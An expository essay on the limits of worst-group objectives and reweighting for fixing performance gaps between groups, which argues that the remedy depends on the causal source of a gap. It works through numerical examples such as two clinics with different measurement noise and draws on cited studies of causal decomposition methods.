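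In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) avoid the non-convexity by considering all bounded prediction functions instead of the parameters of one network. For squared error and cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, they prove that a predictor solves the worst-group problem if it perfectly fits the mixture whose best possible predictor has the highest loss.

Suppose the same input appears in two groups, and its label is "yes" for 90% of group A and 20% of group B. If 3/7 of the training mixture comes from A, the label is "yes" half the time, so the model learns to predict a probability of 0.5 and has a cross-entropy of 0.69 in each group. An even mixture gives a prediction of 0.55, with losses of 0.62 for A and 0.76 for B. A prediction of 0.5 minimizes the larger of the two losses, whether the groups differ because of biology or because one hospital fills in its forms carelessly.

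### What a change of weights can reach

Reweighting can greatly change each group's accuracy. Słowik and Bottou trained a linear classifier on a majority group and a minority group. Average-loss training got 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while the worst-group objective got 83% and 82% right with the same examples and the same type of classifier.

In the simplest version of Słowik and Bottou's algorithm, each round adds another copy of the worst group's examples to the training set. The extra copies help only if giving that group more weight would improve the model's performance on it. They describe a run in which the weight on one group keeps rising but its loss stays the same, because the model is already doing as well on that group as it can. They conclude that the method cannot help there.

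Reweighting can also strengthen a model's reliance on the wrong feature. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²; Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²; X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

One training group has σ² = 10 and the other σ² = 20, and the task is to predict Y by a·X₁ + b·X₂. In both groups X₂ is almost a copy of Y, so the best fit gives it a large weight, b = σ²/(σ² + 1). This weight is 0.91 in the first group and 0.95 in the second, and every mixture of the two gives a value in between. Average-loss training on equal groups gives 0.94. The worst-group objective gives 0.95, because the noisier group's loss is never lower than the other's. No mixture of these two groups produces the rule a = 1, b = 0, which would still work if something later broke the link from Y to X₂.

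A worst-group objective changes how much weight each group gets in training but not the group's data, so it cannot correct a label, add a column or replace a broken instrument.

### The argument from causes

These limits suggest a general argument:

1. A worst-group objective depends on the data only through the group losses.
2. Processes with different causes can produce the same data, and therefore the same group losses.
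3. The right remedy for a gap depends on the process that produced it.

So a worst-group objective cannot choose the remedy.

Group objectives are defined in terms of group losses alone. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) write them as Φ(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)), where f is a predictor and Φ is a rule for combining its losses on m groups. They treat the groups as parties bargaining over one shared model, and Group DRO corresponds to what economists call the Rawlsian solution. They also note that different predictors may have the same losses. A network that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds would score the same under such an objective if their group losses matched.

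The losses contain more information than the final gap, because training uses R_g(θ) for many values of θ. These values could be used, for example, to work out the lowest loss the model can reach on each group, which is where methods based on excess loss start. But two processes that produce the same data also produce the same losses at every θ, so the losses cannot show which process caused the gap.

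Many fairness criteria have a similar limitation. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the group and the true outcome. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, that distribution has eight entries, which group error rates reduce to two numbers.

Different processes can produce the same data. In an example from *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a university records each applicant's gender, some other features and the admission decision. Gender might influence the decision directly, or only through which department people apply to, which affects their chances. Both processes can produce the same joint distribution, although many people would judge them differently. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) has a similar pair of scenarios about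 showing software engineering job advertisements to men and women. The causal graphs differ, but the true and false positive rates can be identical.

Two processes can produce the same gap even if other statistics would distinguish them. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) considers X-ray models that miss disease more often in some groups of patients. The groups might differ in age, how common each disease is, or how often doctors mislabel patients. Attributing the gap to the algorithm requires assuming that the test labels are mostly correct in every group.

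The same cause can also produce different gaps. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took medical images and changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative. They trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the correct ones, using eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. Some images reveal a patient's group much better than others. A classifier that guessed sex from photographs of the retina had an AUC of 0.64, while one that used chest X-rays reached 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

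Where the AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the loss for the mislabeled group tended to grow as the groups became easier to tell apart. Jones and Glocker's explanation is that a network that cannot identify the group has to use one rule for everyone and learns most of that rule from correct labels. So a developer who saw no gap in the retina model could not infer that its labels were correct.

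Jones and Glocker describe one hospital system that scans patients in some places later in the course of their disease, and another that uses a language model to extract labels from radiology reports, which it does less accurately in some languages. Better labels would help in the second case but would do nothing about late scans. Reweighting may make the second problem worse, because the badly labeled group is likely to have a high recorded loss. A worst-group objective would then give that group more weight, and the model would learn the false labels more thoroughly.

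Some performance gaps may not need repair. According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), biological differences can make a disease harder to detect in one group, and average-loss training is then appropriate. In such cases, the gap alone is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of bias.

### One answer for three causes

A very small model shows the whole argument at work. Clinics A and B measure the level of a substance in patients' blood, relative to some reference value, and the model predicts one constant θ for everybody. The readings follow a normal distribution at each clinic, with mean 0 and variance 1 at A and with mean 1 and variance 4 at B. The expected squared error of a constant is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean, so

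R_A(θ) = 1 + θ² and R_B(θ) = 4 + (θ − 1)².

B has the higher loss whenever θ is below 2. B's loss is lowest at θ = 1, where A's loss is 2 and B's is 4, so minimizing the worst-group loss gives θ = 1. If the clinics are equal in size, minimizing the average loss gives θ = 0.5, with losses of 1.25 for A and 4.25 for B. Moving from 0.5 to 1 raises A's loss by 0.75 and lowers B's by 0.25. The mixture in the theorem consists entirely of B.

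B's extra variance of 3 could come from a faulty meter that adds random error to each reading. It could also come from an unrecorded feature, such as the hour of the appointment, if the level falls during the day and A sees all its patients at noon while B sees them at all hours. Or B's patients might really vary more, in ways that no available measurement predicts. If the extra variation is normally distributed in each case, the recorded readings have exactly the same distribution in all three, so collecting more of them would not reveal the cause. The worst-group answer is also 1 in all three cases, even though they need different remedies.

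| Origin of B's extra variance | Remedy | Worst-group θ afterwards | Losses of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty meter | Replace it | 0.5 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Unrecorded hour | Record it and let the model adjust for it | 0.5 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Real variation | None available | 1 | 2 and 4 |

The faulty meter is the most troubling case. Patients presumably care about the error in predicting their true level, not the error in predicting a bad reading. Measured against true levels, both clinics already had a loss of 1.25 at θ = 0.5. At θ = 1, the loss is 2 for clinic A and 1 for clinic B. Using the worst-group objective therefore creates a real gap while narrowing one that existed only in the readings.

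A worse meter at B would not change the answer either. Any variance of 2 or more there gives θ = 1, because B then has the highest loss even at its own best value of θ. Słowik and Bottou warn that the same can happen with a group photographed with bad cameras, where small gains for that group come with a massive loss of performance for everyone else.

### Groups can carry causal knowledge

The argument so far takes the groups as given, but a defender of worst-group objectives can object that people choose groups for a reason. The groups in Waterbirds combine the type of bird with the background because the designers knew that the background should not matter. The gap is caused by the rule for pairing birds with backgrounds, which made two of the groups rare. Reweighting directly addresses that rarity, so the objective does supply the right remedy in this case.

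Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that when researchers shuffle together examples from different sources, they lose information about what changes between sources that would help to separate stable relations from accidental ones. If their example with X₁ and X₂ had a third group in which large random noise replaced X₂, a model that relied on X₂ would do very badly in that group, so the worst-group objective would put almost no weight on X₂. The formula would be the same as before, but the groups would now show that the link to X₂ can break.

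This is a good reply, and it limits the conclusion. A worst-group objective can provide the right remedy when the mix of groups causes the gap and the chosen groups reflect that cause. But someone has to choose those groups before training starts, and the objective can be applied just as well to groups defined by month of birth. Some causes also don't show up in any grouping. If B has one meter and its errors are purely random, dividing the patients by age or sex would not reveal the fault, because the added variance would be the same in every subgroup.

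### How the worst-off fare, and why

Another defence is that the objective does ignore causes, but that this is not a fault. The objective follows a rule known in philosophy as maximin, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off people fare. A relief agency, for example, can be right to feed the hungriest people first without knowing why they are hungry.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) explains why philosophers looked for alternatives to equality. If only equality matters, making someone worse off can count as an improvement even when nobody benefits. This is the levelling-down objection. In an example the paper discusses, ten people each need five units of food to survive, but only forty units are available. Equal shares of four would kill everyone, while unequal shares could save eight people. Rawls's difference principle avoids this problem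 because it ignores gaps. It also suits group objectives better than most theories of justice do, since Rawls illustrated it with the average prospects of social classes.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is common in machine learning. If a screening system finds fewer cancers in one group, a developer can satisfy an equality constraint partly by missing more cancers in the other. They attribute this to measuring fairness only by the gaps between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also describes cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

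Requiring equal errors can even make every group worse off. *Minimax Group Fairness* used arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex. The largest group error under its minimax model was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. With the same kind of classifier, requiring equal errors put every group's error between 0.38 and 0.39. In a second test, which predicted bicycle rentals in Seoul with the seasons as groups, equality raised the errors for winter and autumn and lowered them for no season. These are errors on the training data, but the comparison is between criteria, and a constraint that raises every group's error even there is hard to defend.

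The problem extends beyond prediction. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) looks at the effort people need to make to overturn an unfavourable decision. For the same reason, it recommends reporting the worst group's burden as well as the gap between groups.

Maximin is therefore a better standard than equal error in these cases, whatever the cause of the gap. Applying it, however, can require knowing the cause. Hertweck and colleagues point out that an observer can check equality by looking at the actual distribution, while maximin requires a comparison with the feasible alternatives. Training compares only different parameters for the same model and data. At the clinics, the lowest worst-group loss among constants is 4, but it falls to 1.25 if the meter can also be replaced. A Rawlsian would need to know why B's loss is high to identify replacing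 the meter as an alternative.

The defence also assumes that loss measures how well people fare, which was not true in the case of the faulty meter. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) define maximin in terms of utility, the benefit or harm that a decision brings to the person concerned. A decision rule meets their maximin criterion if no other possible rule would give the worst-off group a higher expected utility. A group's loss is at best a proxy for that utility. Their framework also allows for features that justify unequal outcomes, such as need or merit.

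Under some theories of justice, whether a disadvantage is unjust depends partly on its cause. Luck egalitarians, whom Hertweck and colleagues mention in passing, want equality only in conditions that do not result from people's own choices.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead favour a minimum level of performance for every group, which removes the incentive to level down. But a minimum is also a rule about group performance, so it could require a model to do better at B without showing that the meter was the problem.

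### Assumptions that no method avoids

This argument may seem to single out worst-group objectives unfairly, because if different processes can produce the same data, any method that works from data alone has the same problem.

The literature on causality largely supports this. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data alone are almost never enough to recover counterfactual quantities, such as how often people would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reaches a similar result for statistical tests. Even if a test finds no sign that admission depends on sex among people who applied to the same department, sex could still influence admission directly, because the influences could happen to cancel out in the data. The paper calls fairness "undecidable"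 in such cases. Jones and Glocker go further and describe a "no fair lunch" problem, arguing that every method for reducing bias and every metric for measuring it relies on causal assumptions.

The criticism of worst-group objectives must therefore be narrower. They cannot supply causal knowledge, and they offer few ways to use it. Besides the choice of groups, the main way is through the constant r_g. Someone who knows that B's meter adds a variance of 3 can subtract 3 from B's loss, and the worst-group answer becomes 0.5, as it should be. If the extra variation is real rather than measurement error, the same subtraction is much harder to justify, because B's patients do get worse predictions. Only knowledge from outside the data can settle whether to subtract.

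Słowik, Bottou and two co-authors give practical advice based on their results in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* (2022). Before training a shared model, developers should find the best performance their type of model can reach on each group separately. If any of these results is unacceptable, there is no point in using a worst-group objective yet, and they should investigate why the model does so badly on that group. At the clinics, this check would single out B, whose loss cannot fall below 4. But the loss would be 4 whether the cause was a faulty meter, an unrecorded hour or real variation, so someone would still have to test the meter.

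## The possible causes of a performance gap and how to tell them apart

The table lists eight possible causes to check when a model does badly on one group, with the usual remedy for each. Several can apply at once, and some overlap.

| Cause | What differs between the groups | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | How much data the model had to learn from | Collect more examples from the smaller group |
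| Different feature distributions | How common the hard cases are | Measure something that tells the hard cases apart |
| Different outcome mechanisms | The chance of the outcome among people with the same features | Let the model use group membership, or whatever membership stands in for |
| Different prevalence | How common the condition is | Adjust predictions to each group's prevalence |
| Different presentation | How the same condition shows up in the features | Collect examples of each presentation, or measure the condition another way |
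| Selection | Who gets into the data | Sample again, or correct for the way selection worked |
| Biased labels | How the recorded label departs from the truth | Relabel, or find a better source of labels |
| Missing features | How much unrecorded factors affect the outcome | Record them |

### What reweighting can do about each cause

Having too few examples of a group is a problem with training, so no arrow in a causal graph represents it. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and their results suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely. Reweighting can help when minimising the average loss makes a model worse on a small group, as it did on Waterbirds. But reweighting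 adds no examples, so the model may only memorise the ones it has.

The next four causes correspond to four simple graphs by Pfohl and colleagues. In each graph, either the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and a double-headed arrow connects group membership to either the features or the label. The arrow represents an unrecorded factor.

If the features cause the label and the double-headed arrow points to the features, the groups have different feature distributions, which is called covariate shift. People with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every group, but one group has more of the hard cases. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of predicting who has a job, which should be easier for people aged 25 and under because most are still in school. An older group could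 then have a higher error rate even under the best possible model. Reweighting helps only if the model handles the hard cases worse than it could, either because it is too simple to fit everyone or because the training data contained few hard cases.

If the double-headed arrow points to the label instead, the outcome mechanisms differ, so people with identical features have different chances of the outcome depending on their group. In a simulation by Pfohl's team, a higher value of the only feature made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. A model that takes group membership as an input can fit both groups. Without that input, reweighting improves the model's fit for one group but worsens it for the other.

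In the other two graphs, the label causes the features. With different prevalence, also called label shift, the condition looks the same in every group but is more common in some. In the earlier disease example, 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a shadow on their X-rays. Suppose a model diagnoses everyone who has a shadow. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, this rule gets 15% of them wrong. In a clinic where a tenth are sick, it gets 11% wrong, while calling everyone healthy would get only 10% wrong. A model given the clinic as an input can use the better rule in each. Without that input, changing the clinics' weights can only change which single rule the model uses for both.

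Under different presentation, the condition is equally common in each group but looks different. Accents are an example, since people with different accents pronounce the same sentence differently. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) describes a dermatology study in which a model was more accurate on lighter skin until the researchers trained it further on diverse images. Reweighting can help if the training data contain enough examples of the rarer presentation, but it can't help much if the condition's signs are fainter in one group.

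To represent selection, the graph includes an extra square node, with arrows into it from whatever affects a person's chance of entering the data. In another of Pfohl's simulations, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of selection in both groups, while people with the outcome had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. Suppose half the people in each group with the same feature values have the outcome. Among those selected, the share is 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that fits the selected data perfectly underestimates the risk for everyone, and more so for the second group, but a test set selected in the same way would not reveal the error. Giving the second group more weight leaves its 24% unchanged. Reweighting does correct selection that depends only on group membership, because such selection changes only the groups' proportions.

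To represent biased labels, the graph needs both the true label and the recorded label, with an arrow from the true label to the recorded one and another influence on the recorded label that varies between groups. If 40% of each group has a disease but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in one group, the recorded rates will be 40% and 30%. A model that learns the 30% rate will look accurate on those records. As before, giving the underdiagnosed group more weight can make matters worse. The faulty meter at clinic B is a related problem, although its errors are random.

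A missing feature is an unrecorded variable that directly affects the label. If its distribution differs between groups, leaving it out of the causal graph will make the groups appear to have different outcome mechanisms. Cai's team created an example by removing education from US census data and then predicting employment. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, so two people who matched on the remaining features could have different chances of having a job. A model trained on West Virginia data was 61% accurate in Maryland. Retraining on West Virginia data with education included raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, whereas reweighting the data without education could not have supplied the missing information.

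### Why even the best predictor performs unequally

A performance gap can arise even when there is no fault in the data or the training. Suppose that a single feature X is either 0 or 1, and that in both groups the label is "yes" with probability 0.1 when X = 0 and 0.5 when X = 1. However, X is 1 for 10% of group A and 50% of group B.

The best anyone can do when X = 0 is to predict "no" and be wrong a tenth of the time. When X = 1 the label is a coin toss, so either prediction is wrong half the time. The lowest error rates are therefore

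group A: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

group B: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

There is plenty of data here, and every label is correct. The same predictions are best for both groups, so a worst-group objective cannot reduce B's error by accepting more errors on A, and B's error rate stays at 0.30. Only a new feature that helps separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases among people with the same value of X could lower it. Without one, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make more mistakes on A.

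Other measures of performance also differ between the groups. If the model predicts "yes" whenever X = 1, which is as accurate as any other rule, it finds 36% of the true "yes" cases in A and 83% of those in B. It also wrongly predicts "yes" for 6% of the "no" cases in A and 36% of those in B. But half of the people given a predicted probability of 0.5 are "yes" cases in each group, so that prediction means the same thing in both.

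Pfohl and colleagues studied this question in general. Their ideal predictor gives each person the true probability of the label given the recorded features. A very good model would approach this predictor with unlimited data. The predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of their graphs. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data represent the population accurately and the population contains real disparities.

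The graph does help predict which differences will appear. When only the feature distributions differ, knowing the group does not improve the ideal predictor, and a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. When only prevalence differs, any model that does not use group membership, even a bad one, detects the same share of true cases and wrongly flags the same share of non-cases in every group. Neither guarantee holds when outcome mechanisms or presentations differ. If the ideal predictor also uses group membership, its scores correspond to the same probabilities in every group whatever the graph, but its error rates can still differ.

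### Comparing a group with similar people

Since some gaps come from the mix of people in each group, Pfohl's team proposed a way to remove that influence from the comparison. They call it controlled evaluation, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a variable to control for, such as the features, the label or the model's score.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from that variable, the probability that a person belongs to the group in question.
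3. Weight everyone in the whole population by this probability, which gives the weighted population the same distribution of the variable as the group.
4. Compute the original model's average loss on the weighted population and subtract it from the group's own loss.

A result of zero means that the group fares no differently from other people who resemble it on the chosen variable.

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and that the model's error rate is 0.5 when X = 1 and 0.1 when X = 0 in both groups. X is 1 for 100 people in A and 500 in B, so someone with X = 1 belongs to B with probability 5/6. X is 0 for 900 people in A and 500 in B, so someone with X = 0 belongs to B with probability 5/14. If we weight each person by the probability of belonging to B, the 600 people with X = 1 count as 500, and so do the 1,400 people with X = 0. The weighted population's error rate is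 then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as B's own. Weighting by the probability of belonging to A gives 0.14, which is also A's own error rate, so the difference in the distribution of X accounts for the entire gap between the groups.

A different process can produce the same error rates. Suppose X is 1 for 10% of both groups, A's probabilities are unchanged, and the label is "yes" with probability 0.3 for everyone in B, whatever X is. A model that always predicts "no" again has error rates of 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, and no other model does better on either group. This time the groups have the same distribution of X, so all the weights are equal and the weighted population has an error rate of 0.22. B's error rate is 0.08 above that, and A's is 0.08 below. Controlling for X therefore distinguishes two processes that a worst-group objective would treat alike, because it uses the features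 of individual people, while the objective uses only each group's average loss.

The comparison only narrows down the cause, since the 0.08 could come from a real difference in outcome mechanisms, a missing feature or biased labels. The result also depends on which variable is controlled for. The remaining gap should be zero after controlling for the features if only the feature distributions differ, and after controlling for the label if only prevalence differs and the model doesn't use group membership. A gap that disappears can still be harmful, because unequal living conditions may have caused the differences in features.

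Pfohl's team first checked the method on simulated data from each graph, with 50,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples, and the results generally matched the theory. They then used California census records from 2013 to 2018, divided by race and ethnicity, to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a low-income person under about 65 had public health insurance. Nobody knows the true graph for either task, so they used the method to test what the graph might be.

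In the income task, the features explained much of the gap in performance, and giving the model each person's group improved its predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding the group improved predictions for nearly every group. Covariate shift therefore describes the income task better than it describes the insurance task, where the features probably omit something that affects coverage and varies between groups. The income model's scores also meant something different for the smallest group, a combined category of 8,910 people. Training a separate model for each group fixed this, but adding group membership as a feature did not, which the team thinks may be because the group is small.

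### How a bad model can pass the test

Controlled evaluation can mislead when the model fits the data badly. Suppose that in the first example the label is "yes" with probability 0.8 when X = 1, and the model ignores X and always predicts "no". It is wrong for 17% of A and 45% of B, whereas a model that used X would be wrong for 11% of A and 15% of B. But the bad model makes the same mistakes on people with X = 1 in both groups, so the population weighted to resemble B also has an error rate of 45%, and the difference between that population and B is zero. A developer might conclude that B's cases are hard, when a better model would remove two thirds of B's errors.

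Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, any model that does not use group membership, however poor, passes the test. They recommend reporting the ordinary group results alongside the controlled ones and choosing the variable to control for based on knowledge of how the data arose.

The test is also uninformative when the features almost reveal a person's group, as chest X-rays reveal sex. Hardly anyone in other groups then resembles the group's members, so the weighted population consists mostly of the group itself, and controlling for the features will seem to explain any gap. Clinics A and B, by contrast, recorded no features, so there was nothing to control for except the readings themselves.

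### Splitting the gap into bias, variance and noise

To check whether a model is as good as it could be, Chen and colleagues use the bias-variance decomposition from statistics. It takes a group's expected loss, averaged over models trained on different training sets of the same size, and splits it into three parts. Noise is the loss that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features. Bias is the loss from the typical trained model differing from that best prediction, and variance is the loss from individual models differing from the typical one. (Bias here does not mean prejudice.) The parts add up to the expected loss for squared error, but for error rates some terms need a change of sign, because a random deviation can turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

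A performance gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, and each difference has its own remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the type of model suits one group better, for example when a straight line fits one group's data but the other group's data follow a curve. In that case, the developer should try a more flexible model. A difference in variance calls for more training examples, and a difference in noise calls for more features.

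Predicting 0.5 for everyone at the clinics gives A a loss of 1.25, of which 1 is noise and 0.25 is bias. B's loss is 4.25, of which 4 is noise and 0.25 is bias. The whole gap comes from noise, so neither a better model nor more patients would close it. Chen's team proved that if two groups have different noise, a model can have equal expected losses on them only by adding bias or variance for at least one group. But their noise term combines the effects of the faulty meter, the unrecorded hour and real variation between patients, and they assume the labels are correct.

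A learning curve shows how a group's loss falls as the training set grows, so it can be used to estimate how much of a gap more data would remove. Such curves usually approach the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples. The first term shrinks towards zero, while δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.10 + 1/√n and 0.10 + 3/√n. The gap is 0.20 with 100 examples from each group and 0.02 with 10,000. If the second curve levelled off at 0.20 instead, the gap would shrink towards 0.10 rather than zero.

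Chen's team applied this to a census dataset of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Their model missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed cases by 40%, and the fitted curves imply that it would shrink to about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classified 11% of low-earning men and 3% of low-earning women as high earners, and more data would barely change that gap of about 8 points.

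The remaining gap suggests noise, and a separate estimate supports this. The team compared people with their nearest neighbours in the data and estimated that the lowest possible error rate was between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. They also looked for clusters of people with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. They suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories might help.

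A study of intensive care shows that a group's size is a poor guide to its error rate. The study used clinical notes from 25,879 patients to predict deaths in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates even though their death rates were similar, at about 10% and 11%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so their records would be a sensible place to look for missing features.

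All of this depends on δ, the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and δ is difficult to estimate. At realistic sample sizes, most of the loss is usually the part that shrinks with more data, and estimating noise requires assumptions about the data. Training on excess loss has the same problem, because it compares each group's loss with the lowest loss a model could reach on that group.

### Finding where performance drops

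Another way to split a gap is by the people on whom the model loses accuracy. Cai and colleagues designed their method for a model that does worse in a new population than in the one it was trained on, but the two populations can equally be two groups. Let P be the first population and Q the second, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss in each on people with features x. The two losses are comparable only for kinds of people found in both populations, so the method constructs a shared population S that gives most weight to those kinds. The increase in loss is then

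(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]),

where E means the average over the population in the subscript. The middle terms cancel, leaving the loss in Q minus the loss in P.

The first bracket is large when Q has more of the people on whom the model already did badly in P. Reweighting the training data to look like Q may then be enough. The middle term is large when the same kind of person has a different outcome in Q than in P, which calls for new features or new labeled data. The last bracket is large when the model does badly on people who are common in Q but rare or absent in P, in which case the developer should collect data on them.

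In the example where the lowest error rates are 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, A is P and B is Q. Cai's choice of S gives each kind of person a share proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are that kind's shares in P and Q. About 21% of S then has X = 1, and the model's error on S is 0.182. The gap of 0.16 divides into 0.042, 0 and 0.118. The middle term is the part due to a difference in outcome mechanisms, so none of the gap comes from that difference. In the alternative version, where B's label ignores X, the three terms are 0, 0.16 and 0, so all of it does.

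With many features, nobody can calculate these shares directly, so the method trains a classifier to predict which population each person came from and gives the most weight to people whose population is hardest to predict.

The team tested the advice on employment data with two kinds of selection by age. In the first test, the training set contained nobody over 25, and the model was 66% accurate on the general population. The decomposition attributed most of the drop to the last bracket, and a model trained on people of all ages reached 73%. In the second test, young people were overrepresented in the training set. The first bracket was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting was the right remedy because the training set already included older people.

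The researchers created the problems in these tests, so they knew what the method should find. Similarly, in the education example, the decomposition correctly attributed the drop in Maryland to a change in the relation between features and employment, but a person still had to suggest education as a possible reason for that change.

A test on satellite images shows how treating one cause can aggravate another. A model trained on images from before 2013 had to classify land use in images from 2016 onwards. One popular method trains the network to use features that look the same in both periods. This reduced the loss due to differences in the features, but the relation between those features and land use became less stable, and the model did no better overall than one trained to minimize average loss. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) splits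 the performance gap in more detail and doesn't require a full causal graph, but leaves the choice of the best intervention to future work.

### Tracing a gap along the arrows

A developer who has a causal graph can ask which paths connect group membership to the model's errors. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. An investigation found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave high-risk predictions to Black defendants more often than to white defendants.

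In their graph, race can affect the prediction directly or through prior convictions. It is also associated with age and other characteristics that it does not cause. In the extreme case where race, prior convictions and the other characteristics always coincide, a classifier that used only one of them would produce exactly the same gap in false alarms whichever one it used.

To separate the paths, the method starts with a white defendant who does not reoffend. The direct effect is the change in the chance of a high-risk prediction if the classifier received "Black" as the defendant's race and everything else stayed the same. The indirect effect is the change if the recorded race stayed the same but the prior convictions were those the defendant would have had if Black. The spurious effect compares Black and white defendants who do not reoffend, supposing both had been white, so any remaining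 difference comes from characteristics such as age. Zhang and Bareinboim proved that the gap in false alarms is an exact combination of these effects, whatever the form of the classifier.

Their experiment on artificial data shows why it is useful to measure the separate effects that make up a gap. An unconstrained classifier had a gap of −0.476 and a direct effect of 0.381, which worked in the opposite direction. The researchers then trained a second classifier to halve the gap. Its accuracy was the same, 90.4%, and its gap was −0.238, but its direct effect had risen to 0.620. Subtracting the direct effect from the gap shows that the other effects together stayed at about −0.86. The constraint had therefore narrowed the gap entirely by making the classifier depend more on group membership, which offset the other effects without reducing them. A third classifier, with limits on each effect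 separately, had the same gap as the second, a direct effect of 0.191 and an accuracy of 90.1%.

On the real COMPAS data, the team could not use the graph to estimate the direct effect for classifiers that used prior convictions, so it had to drop that feature. The classifier that then removed the direct effect was 72.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for the unconstrained classifier with all the features. The decomposition also has a narrower purpose than the list of eight causes. It shows through which paths group membership affects the predictions, but it has no separate path for a shortage of training examples, and it assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

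Similar methods can split gaps in outcomes into direct, indirect and spurious effects. In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) examined 466,566 home loans in Washington State. Acceptance rates for Asian and non-Asian applicants differed by only half a percentage point. The team estimated a direct effect of 3 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, but indirect and spurious effects in the other direction nearly cancelled it. They also found that the subgroups most affected by disparities had the largest classification errors, so gaps in outcomes may help to identify gaps in performance.

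ExDis, the system in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, automates the search for such subgroups. The user supplies a causal graph, an outcome and two groups to compare. ExDis finds reasonably large subpopulations defined by attributes that people cannot change, such as age and ethnicity. In each one, it looks for the changeable factor whose estimated effect on the outcome differs most between the two groups. Each subpopulation paired with its factor is a candidate explanation, and ExDis selects a few that do not overlap too much.

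In a survey of technology workers, business and data analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers earned $96,000. One explanation ExDis found concerned white people aged 25 to 34, who made up 35% of the data. Among them, six to eight years of professional coding experience raised pay by an estimated $44,000 for analysts but only $11,000 for developers.

That is a more specific lead than a difference in averages. But the score ExDis uses to rank explanations depends on the difference between the two effects, not on how many people have the experience in question, so a high-scoring factor could account for little of the overall gap. The estimates also depend on the supplied graph being right. A group's loss is also an average, so a developer could in principle use ExDis to search for causes of a performance gap by making the model's loss on each person the outcome. The developer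 would then need a graph of what influences the model's errors, which is harder to draw than a graph of what influences pay.

### Using the cause to choose the remedy: heart scans

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowing the cause of a gap leads to a better remedy than a general method. They studied segmentation, in which a network outlines parts of the heart on magnetic resonance images. Doctors use the outlines to calculate measurements that affect treatment. Earlier work had shown that networks trained mostly on images of white people outlined the hearts of Black people less accurately. In a further investigation, the team traced much of this gap to differences in the images outside the heart.

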